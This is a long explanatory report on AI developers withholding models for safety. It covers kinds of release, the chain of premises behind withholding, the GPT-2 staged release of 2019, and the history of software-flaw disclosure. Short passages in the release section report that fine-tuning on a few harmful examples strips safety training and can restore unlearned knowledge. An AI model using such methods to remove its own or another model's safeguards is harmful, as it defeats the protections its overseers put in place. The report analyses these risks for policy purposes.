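# Withholding AI models for safety: the historical comparisons and where they fail

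## The argument for withholding a model, and how to test a historical comparison

AI developers sometimes keep a model from the public because they judge it dangerous, and governments sometimes press them to. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Defenders of the practice point to older technologies that scientists or governments held back, such as nuclear physics, and to the custom of keeping a software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Critics cite restrictions that failed or that served whoever imposed them, such as the American controls on encryption, which did not stop the program PGP from spreading abroad, and the telephone monopoly's ban on equipment from other makers.

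An early comparison with older technologies appears in Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* called AI dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. It proposed that the field take lessons on openness from other dual-use technologies, and listed risk assessment before publication and central licensing of access among the ideas worth exploring.

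### What a developer gives up at release

The core of an AI model is its weights, a file of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the file can run and alter the model, so deciding whether to release a model is largely deciding who gets the file.

In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send requests over the internet. Because every request passes through those machines, the developer can monitor use, refuse a harmful request, revoke an account, and patch the model for everyone at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with naming this arrangement "structured access". A restricted release works the same way but admits only vetted organisations.

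Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can ask websites to take the file down, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing copies remain and users can share them. The developer also does not see what people do with the model. Filters that ran on the developer's servers to block harmful requests are not included in the download. The weights do retain the model's safety training, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid it. The paper also cites attacks on "unlearning", a family of methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. The developer can publish a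 corrected version, but it helps only the users who install it.

In a staged release, a developer spreads the decision over time by starting with smaller versions or fewer users. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested it in the meantime. A leak can also end a stage early. According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

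| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Anyone the developer admits | Monitor, refuse, revoke, patch |
| Restricted | Vetted organisations | The same, with fewer and better-known users |
| Staged | A group that widens, or everyone with a smaller version first | Stop before the next step, but not recall weights from an earlier one |
| Open-weight | Anyone with the hardware | Publish a new version and ask hosts to remove the old one |

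These are points on a scale, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Controls at the closed end are also imperfect. Some companies let customers train a hosted model further, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's safeguards. A closed release gives the developer the means to act against misuse, but does not guarantee that the developer will notice it.

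### The chain of premises

The safety argument for withholding a model needs six premises. "Keeper" here means the developer or government that holds the model back.

1. The model enables serious harm.
2. It adds to the harm that people could already do without it.
3. Withholding it delays attackers.
4. Defenders use the delay.
5. The keeper deserves trust with the model.
6. Someone will review the restriction and lift it when the reason for it has gone.

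The second premise is usually discussed in terms of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. A model that explains how a disease spreads, for example, may give people nothing they couldn't find in a library. Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, works out the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own trial runs of the procedure, they found that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, but little risk from automated searches for software flaws.

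That second finding is from early 2024 and is now dated. By Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. This put it slightly ahead of two leading closed models, though it remained behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. The procedure has held up better than the result, but it has a weakness because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a series of models could each add a little risk and pass, while the total risk rises a good deal.

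How long withholding a model delays others depends on how far behind they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Withholding a leading model therefore delays an attacker who relies on downloads by roughly that long, or less if the file leaks. The delay matters only if defenders have the capability themselves, or at least a warning, and a fix they can put in place before the time runs out. Withholding can also hurt defenders. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, favour tighter sharing but concede that it may shut out researchers who would have found flaws in the model.

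The same work argues that keeping knowledge among a few leading laboratories eases the pressure to race, but acknowledges that this relies on those laboratories being relatively responsible. If they are not, concentrating power in them could be undesirable. Wasil and colleagues observe that a developer can later release what it withholds today but cannot take back a disclosure, which is a reason for caution under uncertainty. However, the option to release later does little good if nobody has the duty or incentive to use it, and a later release does not make up for the time people went without the model.

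The consequences depend on which step of the argument fails. If the model cannot do serious harm, adds nothing to existing means, or will be matched by a model attackers have next week, withholding it has drawbacks but no safety benefit. If defenders waste the delay, withholding postpones the harm without reducing it. If whoever keeps the model abuses that control, the public can end up worse off than if the model had been released. Without review, a restriction that was right at first stays in place after the reason for it has gone.

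A conclusion that depends on many premises can also be doubtful even when each premise is likely. Six independent premises that are each 90 per cent likely have only about a 53 per cent chance of all being true (0.9 to the sixth power). The real premises are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration. Even if all six are true, they establish only that withholding reduces harm. That reduction must still be weighed against the benefits people forgo, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure does not do this.

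### How a past case supports a claim about a new one

In an argument from history, the features a new case shares with a past one are the reason to expect the same outcome. The argument holds only to the extent that those shared features produced the past outcome.

Suppose a village on a river chains up its only boat every night, and smuggling stops. A village downstream has the same kind of boat and the same problem, so it does the same, but smuggling continues because the river there is shallow enough to wade. The chain worked upstream because nobody could cross without the boat, and the similarities between the two villages had no bearing on that. A mountain village with no river but only one pass would be a better comparison to the first village, because blocking the pass could stop smuggling in the same way.

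Governments have also reasoned this way about war. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were deciding whether to go to war in Vietnam, and an essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes their debate as a dispute over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or more like Korea. Munich stood for the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and for the lesson that concessions invite aggression. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued that such comparisons shaped the advisers' view of the stakes and the chances of success, and that policymakers tend to pick them by surface likeness. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, in *Thinking in Time* (1986), had recommended listing the likenesses and differences before drawing any lesson. The village example suggests also noting whether each likeness affected the outcome.

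*AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas for the legal research institute LawAI, collects 55 comparisons for AI, from electricity to nuclear weapons to an alien mind, and sets out which policies each one highlights. Metaphors have a limited effect on people's policy preferences. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health than people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority of the "virus" group still preferred policing.

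Some writers would drop the comparisons altogether. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that comparing it to any one earlier thing misleads the public. This is a good objection to the claim that AI is "just like" the bomb or the printing press, but it is weaker against narrower comparisons. For instance, encryption software and model weights both raise the question of whether a publisher can recall copies of a file, even if they share little else.

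A comparison can also be useful when it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many used it for purposes that don't require a close resemblance: to borrow concepts, to learn what will not work, or to make ambitious proposals thinkable. These are fair reasons to read nuclear history, but they don't support the claim that withholding a model will work because secrecy about the bomb did. That claim requires the same causes to be present in both cases.

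### Why the record misleads

Failures of secrecy are easier to find than successes, because leaks become known, while outsiders may never learn that a well-kept secret existed. If governments and companies tried to suppress twenty dangerous techniques and succeeded with ten, historians would know of all ten failures but perhaps only two of the successes, from archives opened decades later. They would calculate that secrecy fails in ten cases out of twelve, or 83 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

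The opposite error is also possible. If the authorities restrict a technique and nobody misuses it, they will credit the restriction, though the technique may have been harmless or of no interest to anyone. We would need a second history, without the restriction, to tell which explanation is right. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about nuclear history, which offers no direct counterfactuals. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe add that there is only one such history to learn from and that its records may be biased.

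People also choose their cases after they know how they turned out. Those who favour openness cite PGP, while those who favour control cite a technology that stayed scarce. A fairer method would select cases by what people knew when a restriction began and would include the unremarkable ones, but nobody has a full list to select from. The cases are so few and so different that counting successes and failures proves very little. A single case can still show why a particular restriction worked or failed.

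### Five questions to put to each comparison

*What is the keeper withholding?* A government can watch the mines and factories that produce a material, but an idea can be passed on in conversation. Model weights have something in common with both, since they cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Proposals to control advanced chips treat them as a chokepoint, a scarce input whose control limits who can build the technology, as enriched uranium is for bombs. Hatz notes that advocates of this approach concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that nothing in the nuclear case exactly corresponds to the release of a trained model.

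*How soon will others have it?* Rivals may discover the same thing, steal it or buy it. The relevant figure in a past case is the keeper's lead over the next competent group at the time, because a restriction that held for decades against distant rivals is weak evidence that one would hold against rivals a few months behind.

Another question is whether access helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing a software flaw has traditionally favoured defence, because the maker can repair the software. Maas, in LawAI's review, cautions against assuming the same of AI, since some of the weaknesses it exploits are social, and people's susceptibility to deception can't be fixed quickly. The comparison fits much better when the danger is that a model will find software flaws, so the answer can differ between two uses of the same model.

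*Can anyone undo the release, or the restriction?* A release of open weights cannot be undone. Whether a restriction can be undone is harder to establish from the historical cases, because a rule that is easy to repeal on paper can still last for years after its purpose has gone, particularly if whoever maintains it gains money or influence from it. Useful evidence would be an end date or a body with a duty to reconsider the restriction.

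*Who decides, and who can check?* People who gain from a restriction may still be right about the danger, so their motive alone doesn't show whether the restriction is justified. The test is whether people without a stake could examine the evidence at the time. This is hard in AI because outsiders cannot test a claim about a model they cannot use. A restricted release can give independent evaluators access, but the check is weaker if the developer chooses them and decides what they may publish.

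## GPT-2, 2019: the first language model withheld as a danger

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), called this the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

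### Nine months, four releases

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what such models might do.

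The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from the press coverage, not from OpenAI's announcement, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one such headline overwrought. OpenAI described the model fairly modestly. It said that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but that the model could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

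In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised the strategy in May, when it planned to release larger and larger versions of the model.

| 2019 | Version released | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with a small version while the field discussed the risks |
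| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many groups could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners on misuse and benefits, and little sign of misuse so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it barely more credible than the August version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

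The August decision is the hardest to explain from the evidence. OpenAI released the larger version even though it wrote in its post that month that synthetic text was difficult to detect, and that studies of how convincing people found such text had made it more cautious about releasing models. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters.

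OpenAI made the final release on 5 November (Synced, 2019). By then other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Withholding GPT-2 no longer kept models of that size out of public hands, so in those last months the delay served mainly as a trial of the procedure.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

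*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. During the delay, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger versions for research. It published the results in November 2019 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues.

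Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In their first study, they had the model continue a New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. They took 20 continuations from each of three versions of the model and kept the three or four most readable. Readers judged the selected stories credible about 66 per cent of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and around 75 per cent for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to the result for the original article.

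A propagandist who wants thousands of articles cannot pick through them by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. Each version of the model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text. About 200 people per version, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

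In their comments, many readers noted errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody suspected that the story lacked a human author. The scores and comments show that GPT-2 could produce passable news, but not whether people would have read such stories outside a paid survey or changed their opinions because of them. The results also gave OpenAI a convenient argument for the final release. If the full model was hardly more convincing than the version already public, releasing it added little risk. But OpenAI had set that baseline itself with its August release.

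Detection was the main technical defence. OpenAI's first detector, a simple statistical classifier, distinguished human text from GPT-2's with 88 per cent accuracy for the smallest version of the model and 74 per cent for the largest. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to at least 93 per cent when GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most likely next words. A later detector, a language model trained for the task, was about 95 per cent accurate on the largest version.

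A detector with 95 per cent accuracy would be of little use to a website on its own. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on machine and human writing. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so more than four in five of the posts it flags are human-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or better. Attackers could also make detection harder by training the model further on a particular kind of text. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its simple detector fell to 76 per cent.

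The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tried the same thing with propaganda. Its researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and found that the copies quickly learned each ideology's vocabulary and mostly kept to its positions. Grover, a fake-news detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, failed to identify most of this text as machine-generated. But it almost never mislabeled human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would have been grounds for suspicion.

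OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by mid-May. It found no sign that anyone was writing code for large-scale abuse. But forum monitoring can only catch people who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out work by sophisticated criminals or states, which they considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive. They also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

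OpenAI decided who received early access, and on what terms. Its standard agreement required partners to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but the published summary of the agreement names no one else to judge whether those grounds were real. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access over an unflattering result.

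### The copy from Brown University

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the published code for Grover, a model with a design close to GPT-2's. OpenAI had explained that its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, so they collected a similar set themselves. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it. Their model scored close to OpenAI's on most standard tests of text prediction.

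The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that they had shown it wasn't. They thought publication would help defenders, since many others could also replicate the model and large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

The copy shows that OpenAI's lead over the next competent group was about six months at most. It is weaker evidence that withholding can never work, because OpenAI had held back the finished weights but published much of the information needed to reproduce them. The paper described the method, the small release included the program that splits text into units for the model, and Grover's developers had supplied most of the rest. Even this information did not guarantee a good copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version, but it performed significantly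 worse than the original. He had planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can work on a rival, but it needed to work on every rival, and it failed with the students at Brown. Communication between the groups was also poor. Gokaslan and Cohen reported that they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success, while OpenAI complained that it could learn little about how replication efforts were progressing.

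Withholding a model still keeps it from some people, even if others can rebuild it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publication most helps people who can use a result but could not have produced it. For GPT-2, these were people who could run a downloaded model but had neither the skill nor the $50,000 to train one, such as a small spam business. An intelligence service could have trained its own. OpenAI similarly expected its staged release to affect mainly attackers of low and moderate ability. The delay therefore had the least effect on the attackers OpenAI considered most likely to misuse the model.

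Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publishing does no harm because somebody else will publish anyway. They say a laboratory should ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each group can use the others as an excuse, and a model becomes public even if most of them would have preferred to wait. This seems to be sound moral advice, but a laboratory can't use it to work out how much safety it will gain by waiting alone. In 2019, waiting alone gained a few months. The cost barrier has since almost disappeared. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that a model of the same quality now costs about $73.

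### The objections of 2019

Many researchers thought the announcement was a publicity exercise. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively, and that some saw no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, though it conceded that this is normal practice. It suggested that an accurate headline would have announced an improved text generator. OpenAI benefited from the coverage, but it may also have been sincerely worried. A better criticism is that outsiders had to judge the full model from samples that OpenAI had picked.

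Zhang was more concerned about the damage to research. AI had advanced quickly, he argued, because researchers could build on each other's code and check extraordinary claims for themselves. If a prominent laboratory stopped publishing, others might follow. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date, which OpenAI had not offered.

His main argument was a comparison with Photoshop. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Society has to restrict access to the bomb because knowing about it doesn't protect anyone, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let everyone alter them, but it did society relatively little harm because everyone had heard of it.

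Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that people cannot become suspicious of all text as they have of odd photographs, because they use pictures mostly to support what they say and language to say it. He worried more about fake public support than about any single false article. When someone flooded the American telecommunications regulator with comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed the campaign. A language model could word every comment differently. Knowing that such models exist does not help a reader tell which of 500 commenters are real, and the obvious remedies, such as verifying every user's identity, would remove much of the internet's anonymity.

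Zelikman has the stronger argument about fake crowds. Zhang's comparison to Photoshop also has a gap even where it fits. If public awareness made Photoshop safe, OpenAI could raise awareness by announcing GPT-2 and showing samples, without releasing the weights. Zhang anticipated this objection and answered that open models, through art and websites that anyone can try, reach a much wider public than a research announcement does. That is plausible, though by the summer of 2019 people could already try the smaller versions online.

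Zelikman expected a copy of GPT-2 within months and conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from fake support, could build their own. His remaining defence of withholding it was that the field should practise working out its rules on a case with limited consequences, before it had to decide about a more dangerous model.

Developers did get some practice in withholding models. Grover's developers at first withheld their larger versions, the AI company Hugging Face kept some models private, and OpenAI published its partnership agreement for others to reuse. But The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) concludes that gradual release did not catch on. Developers instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. The Decoder also quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who judged in 2019 that the staged release achieved little because the work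 was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Withholding a model as practice can also do harm if people take it for a false alarm, because they will then be less likely to believe the next warning.

### What "the harm never came" can show

The Decoder reports that the harms feared from GPT-2 never occurred, and suggests that this was partly because alternatives had already become available. Some people conclude that later warnings about AI models are equally unfounded. Whether that follows depends on why the harms didn't occur, and there are four possible explanations.

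One view is that OpenAI raised a false alarm, because GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. There is good evidence for this. The model needed several attempts to produce a good sample, and OpenAI itself found that it was still difficult to produce convincing template messages consistently without much human supervision. A spammer who must read the output and discard half of it saves little effort compared with writing the messages. The surveys are evidence against this view, since readers found even unselected stories fairly credible, but a disinformation campaign also needs accounts, an audience and a way past the websites' defences.

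The record gives little support to another possibility, that the precaution worked. It could have worked only if somebody used the nine months to put a defence in place, or if people who would have abused the model lost interest during the delay. The detectors were not accurate enough to use alone, and Gokaslan and Cohen's copy was available for more than two months before OpenAI released its own. If the delay had been preventing widespread abuse, that abuse should have appeared after the copy or the full release. Greater public awareness may have helped a little, but nobody has measured how much.

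OpenAI may also have been right about the kind of danger but too early in expecting it from GPT-2. This would fit its statements at the time. In February it expected safety concerns to grow, and in November it predicted that text generators would be more likely to attract misuse as their output became more reliable. But a warning without a date is almost impossible to refute, because whoever issues it can always say that the danger is still to come.

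Under the remaining explanation, stronger models later did the harm OpenAI had feared from GPT-2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this more for fraud than for politics. It describes the use of AI-generated content in scams and fraud as well documented, though systematic data on how common and serious these cases are remain scarce. It describes the use of AI to manipulate opinion as documented but not widespread. Some of the fraud also relies on cloned voices and faked images, so not all of it matches a warning about text.

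The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, concern about its successors was reasonable, and the worst predictions about a flood of machine-written propaganda have so far not come true. Criminals' use of much better models for fraud years later does not show that withholding GPT-2 was right, because holding back one model for nine months in 2019 could not have prevented it.

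The failure of the GPT-2 warning is a reason to doubt a later warning only if the new model is also weak or easy to replicate. In 2019, OpenAI based its case on samples of the model's output and a list of possible misuses of the text. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could point to flaws the model had already found in working software.

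## Software flaws: when publishing a danger makes people safer

Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security in the dispute over GPT-2. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay of GPT-2, saying such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a text generator, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness, as in information security.

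Security researchers came to favour publishing software flaws only after a long dispute, and their reasons depend on facts about software that may not hold for AI.

### From lock-picking to deadlines

During the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked a well-regarded Chubb lock. He then spent 51 hours over 16 days opening a Bramah lock that its makers had displayed for decades with a prize for anyone who could pick it. Some people complained that he was teaching burglars. His defenders replied that burglars already knew more about locks than he could teach them, but that honest customers didn't know how weak their locks were.

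In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs made a related argument that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy steals the system. An army should therefore rely only on the secrecy of the key, which it can change in minutes, and not on the design, which it cannot easily replace once the enemy has captured a machine. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the modern preference for openness in security to this principle, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened to "The enemy knows the system being used." "Security by obscurity" means relying on a hidden design instead. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder. They object to hiding as the main protection because it gives a false sense of safety and keeps away outsiders who would have noticed mistakes.

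Kerckhoffs's principle covers how to build a system, but not what to do when someone discovers that an existing system is broken. From 1988, researchers who found a flaw could report it to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacted the software's maker, known as the vendor. Many researchers came to believe that vendors who asked for silence used it to avoid fixing the flaw. The vendor had to pay for the repair, while its customers suffered most of the damage from a break-in. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites evidence that companies also lost market value when flaws in their products became public. Some vendors retaliated, and Hall and colleagues describe how researchers faced lawsuits and attacks on their reputations.

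Researchers responded with full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw at once. Sometimes they included exploit code, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, became the best-known place for full disclosure. Supporters said publication forced vendors to act and let users protect themselves, while opponents said it left users defenceless until a patch arrived.

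In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that administrators could use to scan their own networks for weaknesses and intruders could use to scan other people's. Press reports warned of a wave of break-ins, but none on that scale followed. SATAN resembles an AI model more than a bug report does, because it was a tool for searching. However, it looked only for weaknesses that experts already knew about and mostly knew how to fix.

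Under the compromise, known as coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes after a patch or a deadline, whichever comes first. A vendor can therefore no longer delay publication by doing nothing. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days in 2014. Since 2021, Project Zero has generally waited another 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install it.

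The length of the deadline matters because a rushed vendor may write a bad patch, while a slow one leaves users exposed to anyone else who has found the flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that sets the deadline and a vendor that responds to it. According to Arora and colleagues, an earlier version of this analysis found that neither secrecy nor instant publication was best, and that a shorter deadline could make the vendor work faster.

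### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, the directory that converts a web address into the number of the machine that hosts the site. When a server looks up an address, it accepts the first reply that carries the right identification number, one of 65,536 possibilities. Kaminsky realized that an attacker could make a server repeat the lookup as often as they liked, keep guessing until a forged reply matched, and then send the server's users to a fake site. Most of the major directory software had the flaw.

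Kaminsky told a few engineers, and on 31 March they met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a repair. Each server would also send its lookups from a randomly chosen port, giving forgers a second number to guess and raising the number of combinations from 65,536 to as many as four billion. The vendors worked in secret for three months and released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced the flaw but planned to withhold the details until a conference in August, and he asked other researchers not to speculate publicly.

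The details stayed secret for 13 days. One researcher published a largely correct guess, and a security company then briefly posted the full explanation on its blog. Attack code followed within days, while many servers still lacked the patch.

The flaw stayed secret while a small group prepared the patches, but the secret got out once thousands of experts knew where to look. The patches were available by then, so the delay had served its purpose, although administrators had less time to install them than Kaminsky had hoped.

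### The evidence on patches and attacks

Publishing a flaw seems to make vendors patch it faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus and found that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than closed-source companies. The study was observational, and security researchers chose which flaws to publish early. The true effect could be larger than the estimate if they mainly chose flaws from vendors they expected to be slow, or smaller if they mainly chose flaws that were easy to fix.

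Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks using honeypots, computers that exist only to attract intruders. They searched the traffic to 14 honeypots for attempts to exploit 328 randomly selected flaws, during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws. For each period, the researchers classed each flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

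They estimated the effects in several ways. The figures below are changes in the number of attacks per machine per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a flaw that is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average changes between groups of flaws | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression that compares each flaw with itself over time | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Model that also includes the time since publication and patching | A rise, then a gradual decline | About 31 fewer |

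Publication increased attacks under every method, but the estimated effect of a patch was to increase attacks under some methods and reduce them under others. The figure of 31 is also hard to take literally, because the average published flaw in the sample attracted less than one attack per machine per day. Because so few flaws were attacked, several weeks of heavy attacks could have changed the results considerably.

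A simple model in the same paper shows why a patch could increase or reduce attacks. Suppose an attacker tries *k* machines at random, a fraction *n* of them run the flawed software, and a fraction *θ* of those have the patch. The expected number of successful attacks is *k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*). With 10,000 attempts and flawed software on one machine in ten, the attacker breaks into 1,000 machines before anyone patches, and 50 once 95 per cent of users have installed the patch. But attackers can also learn from a patch what the vendor changed, which makes exploit code easier to write. They gain this benefit immediately, while *θ* rises only as users install the patch.

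The timing of attacks fits this explanation. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Attackers apparently learned from the patch and expected many users to be slow to install it.

The honeypots also recorded attacks on flaws that nobody had yet published, which made up 37 of the 153 instances in which a flaw was attacked during one of the periods. This partly supports Hobbs's defenders, since some attackers did not need to wait for publication. But honeypots miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and the researchers counted attempts, not damage, so more attacks after a patch may still do less harm if most of them fail.

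*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later study, compared flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Fully disclosed flaws were more likely to be attacked, and the attacks spread faster and reached more targets. This supports coordination over immediate publication, but not permanent silence, which the study did not examine. Defenders may also have less time now than in 2003. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots detected attacks on a 2022 flaw in a Fortinet network product within six days of the release of exploit code.

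The studies therefore partly support both sides. Disclosure leads to earlier patches but also to more attacks, and users benefit overall only if they install the patches quickly enough.

### What attackers and defenders gain

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe generalised these considerations to scientific research. They compare how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent harm. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so research that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

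Publishing research gives attackers little if they would have discovered the same knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. Otherwise, how much it helps them depends on whether they can use it. They must come across the research and understand it, and they may need money or further skills to turn it into an attack. Defensive research can help them too, because a description of a detector may show how to evade it.

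Defenders might also have found the knowledge on their own. A warning adds little if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, but a lot if a system has many hidden weaknesses. Publication may also persuade more people to work on a defence, which helps only if an effective defence is possible. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of the basic design. Detecting an attack is sometimes enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks can overwhelm any defence.

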